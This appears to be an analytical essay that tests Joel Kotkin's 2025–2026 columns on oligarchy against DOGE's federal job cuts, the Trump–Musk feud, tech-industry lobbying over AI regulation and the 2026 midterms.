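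DOGE and the president's parallel orders had a much larger effect on staff. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that 22 of the 24 largest agencies together lost 11.3 per cent of their employees between December 2024 and January 2026. About 378,000 people left and 127,000 joined. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which also counts postal workers and smaller agencies, recorded a fall of 274,000 federal jobs in 2025, the largest in any calendar year since 1946. That is three times the number of jobs the federal government had added in the period Kotkin complained about.

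### The record against the conditions

Some of the evidence that DOGE was pursuing revenge comes from its own side. A sympathetic writer in City Journal credited it with dismissing Trump's ideological opponents and called it, at its best, "targeted de-wokification". The conservative Washington Examiner's *What DOGE’s failure says about Trump’s second term* complained that Musk's team had fired people with "arrogant and indiscriminate glee". There was no common ground with Democrats either, and the $9 billion package passed without any of their votes.

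The cuts also went against Kotkin's advice not to wipe out departments. The Department of Education lost almost half its staff, and the Agency for International Development, which ran most foreign aid, shrank from 4,895 employees to 258. The Department of Defense lost about 83,000 civilian employees, nearly a third of the total decline that GAO recorded, though Kotkin had wanted to spare the people who run military bases. The Postal Service, which he had also wanted to protect, lost only about 6,000 jobs.

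It is harder to tell whether the cuts reached the upper levels, but GAO's breakdown of departures by occupation, length of service and place gives some idea. About 65 per cent of the 16,525 people who left the Department of Agriculture in the third quarter of 2025 held professional or administrative jobs, and hardly any were manual workers, so most of them plausibly belonged to Kotkin's clerisy. Yet only 5.6 per cent had worked in Washington and a third came from the Forest Service, which would make many of them parish priests in Kotkin's comparison. At the Department of Energy, 34 per cent of probationary employees left, compared with 19 per cent of all staff. Most probationary employees are new to their jobs, so the cuts there fell hardest on the people with the least power.

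DOGE's record looks better on mass dismissals, at least formally. About 83 per cent of those who left the 22 agencies retired or resigned, including 129,000 who accepted several months' paid leave before they went. Only 2 per cent lost their jobs in formal layoffs. Restraint was not the only reason, since judges temporarily blocked layoffs at about 20 agencies, and in November 2025 Congress cancelled the most recent ones and barred more until the end of January. Many employees also left while their agencies were preparing layoffs, and may have resigned to avoid being laid off.

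### Musk's exit and the quarrel with Trump

Musk left the government on 30 May 2025 and within days was attacking Trump's main tax and spending bill because it would add to the deficit. Mounk reports in *The End of Silicon Politics* that Trump replied on 5 June that Musk was upset about losing the electric-vehicle mandate. The remark partly supports Kotkin, who had predicted that Tesla might suffer, but if Trump was right, Musk's business interests did affect his politics, which undercuts Kotkin's case. However, Trump had good reason to belittle a critic, and Musk's stated objection was consistent with what he had tried to do at DOGE.

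The Wikipedia article *Trump–Musk feud* dates the quarrel from 5 June to 21 September, with a three-week pause in June. Musk claimed that Trump owed him the election, and he announced a new party, the America Party. The two men met again at a memorial service for the activist Charlie Kirk, and in November Musk attended a White House dinner. By then DOGE had faded away. According to Ma, the head of the government's personnel office told Reuters that it no longer existed as a central body. Its temporary organisation formally ended on 4 July 2026.

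On the day the quarrel became public, Kotkin (2025) explained it in *Musk's outbursts reveal a deeper rift in MAGA* as a conflict between the billionaires and the populists in Trump's coalition. He wrote that oligarchs of either party oppose tariffs, limits on immigration and higher taxes on themselves. He did not mention DOGE by name or return to the conditions he had set in February.

This is hard to reconcile with the February column, in which Kotkin treated cutting government as Main Street's cause and put Musk and small-business owners on the same side. In June he described spending cuts as something Trump's "tech bros" wanted, and said these men cared chiefly about enriching themselves. He set them against the working- and middle-class voters who had elected Trump, and cited the Republican senator Josh Hawley's warning that cuts to social programmes could cost the party those voters.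 He also thought the White House was treating small businesses much worse than billionaires. The two columns do not flatly contradict each other, since a person can want fewer bureaucrats and still defend social spending. But by June Kotkin no longer presented Musk as an ally of the people who pay for government, and he did not explain what had changed his mind.

### Objections

Few commentators disputed that Trump and Musk were attacking educated professionals. UnHerd (2025) quoted the left-leaning writer Ed Kilgore, who thought the White House wanted to drive them to political and cultural extinction. Commentators disagreed about which group Trump and Musk represented. Two weeks before Kotkin's column, Brooks (2025), in *Can We Please Stop Calling These People Populists?*, argued that one part of the educated elite was attacking another. Trump and Musk both have Ivy League degrees, and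 Musk's recruits included a Harvard student and a man who had given up a seven-figure salary. Brooks thought their targets revealed their motive. The largest savings would have to come from entitlements such as pensions and health care, but DOGE went after foreign aid, science and universities, where it expected to find progressives.

Drawing on the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, Leighton Woodhouse made a similar case in Compact. He divided the elite into those rich in money and those rich in "cultural capital", the education and manners that bring status. In his account, the rich want markets to decide more, the credentialed want experts to decide more, and both sincerely believe they serve the public. These groups closely resemble Kotkin's oligarchs and clerisy, but Woodhouse gave the working class no part in the fight.

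Kotkin could reasonably reply that leaders often come from a higher class than their followers. Lawyers and officials, for example, made up much of the Third Estate's delegation in 1789. What matters is whose interests the leaders serve, but by that test DOGE did little for its supposed beneficiaries. The Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small firms, lost 37 per cent of its staff. Kotkin might say that shopkeepers need lower taxes and fewer rules more than they need a federal agency, but DOGE did not bring them lower taxes or the deregulation they wanted.

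Another objection is that the cuts would hurt people who rely on public services. Brooks wrote that the victims would include AIDS patients in Africa and Americans whose cancer treatments would arrive later because research had slowed. Woodhouse in Compact compared working-class Americans to the children in a divorce, who suffer from a quarrel they did not start. Kotkin acknowledged in February that even some populist conservatives feared for vulnerable workers, but he did not answer them. The Department of Veterans Affairs later lost about 35,000 employees, and the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions, lost nearly 14 per cent of its staff. Staff numbers alone do not prove that veterans or pensioners got worse service. Kotkin could also reply that working people pay for waste as well as using services, and that his own conditions would have protected front-line staff, though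 this is a better defence of the programme he recommended than of the one Musk carried out.

The last objection would hold even if DOGE had saved everything it claimed. Brookings, a Washington think tank, describes how Musk and people from several of his companies received highly unusual access to sensitive government data. On this view, a private businessman whose staff can see the state's records has gained power, regardless of what happens to the clerisy. Kotkin should have found this troubling, since he had long argued that technology firms grow powerful by controlling digital systems that others depend on. In the February column, he calls DOGE's work an audit and does not discuss the data. He comes closest to answering the objection when he says that Democrats had not minded Google executives constantly being at the Obama White House. That may show that the Democrats were hypocritical,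 but visiting the White House does not give someone access to the government's files.

A stronger reply is that Musk's access depended on Trump and that his role in government ended after four months. This is true of his formal authority, but it is less reassuring about what his team learned while it had access. Ma also reports that several DOGE officials stayed on in other federal offices after he left.

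## Whether rival oligarchs limit each other or concentrate power

Kotkin thought the quarrel among billionaires could help ordinary Americans, regardless of what the billionaires wanted from it. In his January 2025 column for The Spectator, he called the new rivalry a marked improvement on the "groupthink" of the Biden years and a rare chance for people without power "to force the oligarchs to compete for their favor". But he also wrote there that concentrated oligarchic power is a profound threat to democracy "whatever its political orientation".

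Both claims can be true. Tenants may do better with two rival landlords than with one, and better still if they own their homes. But rivalry helps the public only if the rivals want different things, and by October 2026 Kotkin was describing the big technology firms as a power that no Western government could control.

### What the public could bargain with

Kotkin cited two precedents, writing that conflict between manufacturers and aristocrats hastened the rise of Britain's Labour Party, and that American opposition to powerful trusts laid the basis for the New Deal. Only the British case involves rivalry among the rich. Kotkin did not explain how that rivalry helped workers, but a well-known example comes from the 1840s. In 1846 manufacturers won the repeal of tariffs on imported grain, which promised cheaper bread at the landowners' expense. A year later, many landowners in Parliament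 voted to limit factory hours for women and young people, at the manufacturers' expense.

For the same thing to happen in America, the public must have something billionaires want, and the billionaires must disagree about an issue the public cares about. The public has votes, and residents can sometimes block a data centre or factory. Customers have less power because it is hard to boycott a company when there are few alternatives. Engineers can threaten to quit, but they are not the "marginalized hoi polloi" Kotkin had in mind.

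Kotkin named climate and trade as the main issues dividing the billionaires. Climate fits his argument well, because voters on either side had rich allies. Jeff Bezos, Michael Bloomberg and the investor John Doerr wanted net zero emissions, while Trump's energy donors wanted more oil and gas. Trade fits less well, because by June he was writing that oligarchs of either party opposed tariffs, limits on immigration and higher taxes on themselves. Voters who want any of these policies can choose between parties, but they cannot turn to one group of billionaires for support against another.

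### Control of markets

By April 2025 Kotkin was giving more weight to concentration. In his Quillette article *The Changing Politics of Oligarchy*, he wrote that oligarchs have "no permanent politics, just interests", and that billionaires' moves between parties mattered less than the control a handful of people and institutions had over communications, finance, consumer choices and culture. He thought the challenge to the oligarchs that some right-wing commentators saw in Trump's populism was largely "illusory", because Trump's backers on Wall Street and in Silicon Valley profited from the same concentration.

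Kotkin reported that Google and Apple account for nearly 90 per cent of mobile browsers worldwide, that those two and Microsoft have about the same share of operating systems, and that three firms take two-thirds of online advertising revenue. These figures show that a few companies control much of how people reach information, but not that their control is growing. In the same essay he quotes Peter Thiel as saying that Google and Facebook alone took 84 per cent of digital advertising outside China in 2017. The two advertising figures cover different markets, but if they are at all comparable, the business has become less concentrated.

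Kotkin also often compares the stock market value of technology firms with the GDP of countries. This is misleading because a company's value reflects all the future profits investors expect, while GDP measures one year's output. His comparison of revenues is better. In 2020 Apple, Google, Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft together took in $1.072 trillion, more than half the revenue of all fifty state governments combined.

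His remedy was to restore "a climate of entrepreneurial opportunity and competition", but he named no law that would do it. He complained that Google favoured its own shopping service, that Amazon mined the data of independent sellers, and that the biggest firms take over their rivals. These complaints point towards stricter competition law. But Kotkin also reported that Biden's attempt to regulate mergers had alienated investors and founders, and he thought the Democrats might have to abandon Biden's regulatory policies to win them back. The most serious problem with his argument from rivalry is that the parties would then be competing for the oligarchs' favour by giving up the remedy he wanted.

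How Meta, Google and Amazon behaved after the 2024 election supports his remark about interests. According to a review essay in Compact, the technology industry had backed the Democrats for three decades, and in 2016 its employees gave Hillary Clinton $60 for every dollar they gave Trump. After Trump's second victory, each of the three firms gave $1 million to his inauguration. Kotkin wrote that the oligarchs "tripped over themselves to pay fealty", and that Google need not worry about its $32 billion purchase of the security firm Wiz if it continued to do so. He also thought Bezos was delighted that Trump's officials had rescinded Lina Khan's merger rules, but that was premature, because her successor at the Federal Trade Commission had said in February that he would keep her merger guidelines.

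Kotkin expected most of these firms to leave Trump as easily as they had joined him. But he thought Musk, Thiel and David Sacks had made a real ideological break with the Democrats, and that defence firms could become a lasting base for Trump's movement. So he still saw some room for rivalry, and he hoped populists of the right and left might use it to advance a shared agenda.

### AI policy as a test

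Artificial intelligence is a good test of that hope. According to a figure Kotkin cited in 2026, Americans favour some form of AI regulation by 20 to one. AI companies come from both of his camps, so if billionaires compete for the public's favour, at least some of them should have supported regulation.

Trump began removing restrictions on AI in January 2025 and published an "AI Action Plan" that July, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts. Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1. In December Trump instead issued an executive order directing his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold federal money from them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) describes the order as a gift to industry lobbyists at the expense of the consumers and advocates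 who had spent years pressing for state laws.

Sacks was Trump's adviser on both AI and cryptocurrency. The December order gave him a role in identifying state laws to challenge and in drafting a federal law to override them. In April, Kotkin had described him only as the "crypto tsar" and an outsider to the corporate elite. His being an outsider made little difference on this issue, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had reportedly lobbied for the ten-year ban too.

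Public Notice's *Big tech is coming for the midterms* reports that Leading the Future, a group funded by Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Meta planned to spend $65 million through its own super PACs. Both efforts favoured candidates who wanted light regulation, although Kotkin had placed Andreessen with Trump and Meta with the Democrats.

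Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, was the main exception. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This was the closest any large AI firm came to competing for the public's favour in Kotkin's sense. Anthropic also refused to let the government use Claude for domestic surveillance or for weapons beyond human control. On 27 February Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a threat to the national security supply chain and banned it from government contracts. OpenAI and Musk's xAI quickly offered their own models instead.

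Rival firms disagreed here, but their competition made it easier for the government to get around the refusal. Dispatches suggests that the ban might fail anyway because Claude was already deeply embedded in government systems. Either way, the outcome depended on what the companies and the government needed from each other, and the public had little say. In *Elon Musk Is Reinventing Capitalism* (Bateman, Tarnoff and Slobodian, 2026), Jon Bateman, a podcast host for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, pointed out that the usual politics had reversed, with a private company defending what many would call progressive values against the government.

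Voters had somewhat more effect. By March 2026, with the midterm elections approaching, Trump's AI plan included some protection for children and for communities facing higher electricity bills, though it would still have overridden state laws. In late September, technology executives promised at the White House to adopt safety policies voluntarily. Dulani (2026), in *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*, dismissed this as a "pinky-swear", and it falls well short of regulation. Still, the 99–1 vote and the March concessions suggest that politicians who feared the public restrained the industry more than rival billionaires did.

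### Kotkin's columns of 2026

In 2026 Kotkin became much more hostile to the technology billionaires as a group. In May, as those in California complained about a proposed wealth tax, he called them an establishment under threat and told them to take some responsibility, since they had backed the left for years (Kotkin 2026, *Tech Bros Are Getting What They Deserve*). He noted that Meta and Google were cutting jobs while announcing large profits, and that California's share of the country's high-tech jobs had fallen from 19 to 16 per cent since 2022.

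Kotkin (2026) then wrote a Telegraph column, *The Anti-AI Backlash is Building Against Tech Oligarchs Playing God*, which his website republished on 1 June. He argued that technology leaders had "genuflected" to Trump and so angered their own workers and left-leaning voters. Many conservatives, he wrote, had not forgiven the big platforms either for how they had treated dissent over Covid policy and the scandals around Hunter Biden. Trump's nationalist supporters also objected to the industry's use of cheaper migrant workers, though Kotkin exempted "oligarch-loving Trump" himself. He added that Californian progressives were opposing data centres and that the resistance had spread to Republican states such as Idaho.

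Kotkin objected to AI mainly because of its effect on work. He thought programs such as ChatGPT could already outperform most college graduates at analysis and basic writing, and that firms were using AI to carry out mass layoffs. He feared that AI was making the oligarchical socialism he had predicted in 2018 "ever more probable". He also thought people would become less intelligent if they no longer needed to reason, and he called opposition to AI a fight for "the last remnants of human dignity". Some evidence supports his warning about jobs, including high unemployment among recent computer science graduates, but he gave none for a decline in intelligence.

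A week before this column appeared on his website, Kotkin celebrated SpaceX's share sale as a return to physical industry. In the June column, he mentioned Musk only as a once-admired figure who now had more detractors than fans. He did not say whether his criticism of "tech overlords" covered Musk, who owned a large AI company.

Kotkin went further in spiked on 10 October, arguing that the technology leaders held the real power at a dinner they attended with Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The press had portrayed the dinner as oligarchs paying homage to politicians. Kotkin compared the oligarchs to the barons who forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215, though he did not expect a new charter of rights. Trump, whom he called "clearly cowed", wanted only light supervision of AI. Kotkin expected the established giants to stay on top even after the stock bubble burst, because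 they have other income and own much of the AI industry.

This is hard to reconcile with the genuflecting in June. Both accounts could be true if flattery were an easy way for powerful firms to get what they wanted, and on AI regulation they mostly did get it. But Trump had banned Anthropic from government work in February, which a president intimidated by tech firms would not have done.

Kotkin's view of what the split among oligarchs could achieve changed considerably after January 2025, when he saw their rivalry as an opportunity for everyone else. Writing in spiked in autumn 2025, he imagined a future President Gavin Newsom making a pact with ten giant technology and finance firms and introducing a basic income to head off a populist revolt. In that scenario, the public gets only an allowance, and the firms keep their hold on the economy. By 2026 he hoped for a public backlash against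 the whole industry. He still thought most of the industry leaned Democratic, and in October he still listed SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril as exceptions.

### Dependence on Musk

The historian Quinn Slobodian and the technology writer Ben Tarnoff raise an objection that bears on Kotkin's argument, though they were not replying to him. They dispute the common belief that men like Musk want a small state. In Chicago Booth's podcast interview *How ‘Muskism’ Is Changing American Capitalism*, Slobodian argued that Musk wants the government as a client that cannot manage without him. SpaceX handles almost all of the American government's space launches. Musk's satellite network, Starlink, provides battlefield communications, and Slobodian said Musk switched it off for Ukrainian forces during an offensive in late 2022. Buying such services lets a government do more, but it has to worry about what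 the owner will decide.

Slobodian distinguished this from ordinary cronyism, in which well-connected firms use political favours to protect outdated technology. SpaceX has cut the cost of putting mass into orbit by more than 90 per cent, so governments have good reason to use it, which makes their dependence harder to end. This is awkward for Kotkin, who admires Musk for the industrial achievements that give him this leverage. The dependence also weakens the argument that rival oligarchs limit each other, because a government with only one realistic supplier cannot make suppliers compete. The reviewer in Compact concludes that the industry's alignment with Trump may be brief, but that its merger with the state will probably last.

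Technology firms also depend on the state. In the academic forum *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler describe how competition with China has allowed Washington to make demands of these firms. The Trump administration reprimanded Apple, for example, for moving production to India and Vietnam instead of the United States. They also quote Jamie Merchant's description of the tech right as "an aspiring oligarchy overthrowing an old one by seizing government power". This resembles Kotkin's "alt-oligarchy", but it suggests that new oligarchs could replace the old ones, in which case the public would benefit only while the two groups were competing.

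### Visibility and the limits of money

The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller partly supports Kotkin. In *Oligarchs are more visible than ever. That also makes them more vulnerable*, Müller (2025) argued that rich men usually protect their wealth discreetly, through lawyers and accountants. Once they stand beside a president or run part of his government, voters can blame them for conflicts of interest and broken promises. So Musk's alliance with Trump could help the public, as Kotkin had hoped, though for a different reason. Müller trusted trade unions, civil society and democratic politics, and did not expect the billionaires to restrain one another. Drawing on Jeffrey Winters, whom Kotkin also cites, he observed that oligarchs across the political spectrum share an interest in defending their fortunes.

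The backlash Kotkin described in June 2026 fits Müller's account better than Kotkin's own column of January 2025. The billionaires had become unpopular with both sides, and competing with each other had not won anyone over. Early in 2026, Talking Points Memo had reported signs that even Republicans would try to turn public anger over layoffs and electricity prices against the billionaires.

A different objection is that money buys much less political power than either Kotkin or the left believes. Kamala Harris's campaign raised far more than Trump's, and she lost. Dresdale (2026), in *The Oligarchy Myth*, made this argument against Senator Bernie Sanders and his allies. The investor Tom Steyer spent over $200 million of his own money on the 2026 primary for governor of California and did not reach the general election. Michael Bloomberg spent over $1 billion on the 2020 Democratic presidential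 primaries and won only American Samoa.

These examples show that money cannot rescue an unappealing candidate, but they don't show whether donors influence the candidates who win, so Dresdale also cites research on policy. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found in 2014 that the preferences of the rich overwhelmingly shape policy, but Alexander Branham and colleagues replied that the middle class usually wanted the same things. When the two groups disagreed, the rich won only 53 per cent of the time. This seriously challenges claims of oligarchy, although winning about half of these disputes is still a lot for so small a group. The "rich" in this research are also roughly the top tenth of earners, so the findings say little about billionaires.

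The objection counts against Kotkin's statement in January 2025 that wealthy donors have too much power, which he supported only with a poll in which 80 per cent of Americans agreed. In Quillette, he ranked donations below control of communications and markets. The objection does not apply to that argument, because Google's share of the browser market, for example, does not depend on who wins an election.

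The midterm elections of November 2026 gave the doubters another example. Catzeflis (2026), in the newsletter post *Trump has been cut down to size*, put Musk's spending on the Texas races for senator and governor at $474 million, and both of his candidates lost. The journalist Jason Koebler (2026), in *‘There Is One Fight’*, called the national results a wholesale rejection of Silicon Valley's worldview. That may be partly right, but he also listed the war in Iran, fuel prices and tariffs among the ways Trump had raised the cost of living, and any of these could have lost Republicans votes independently of technology billionaires.
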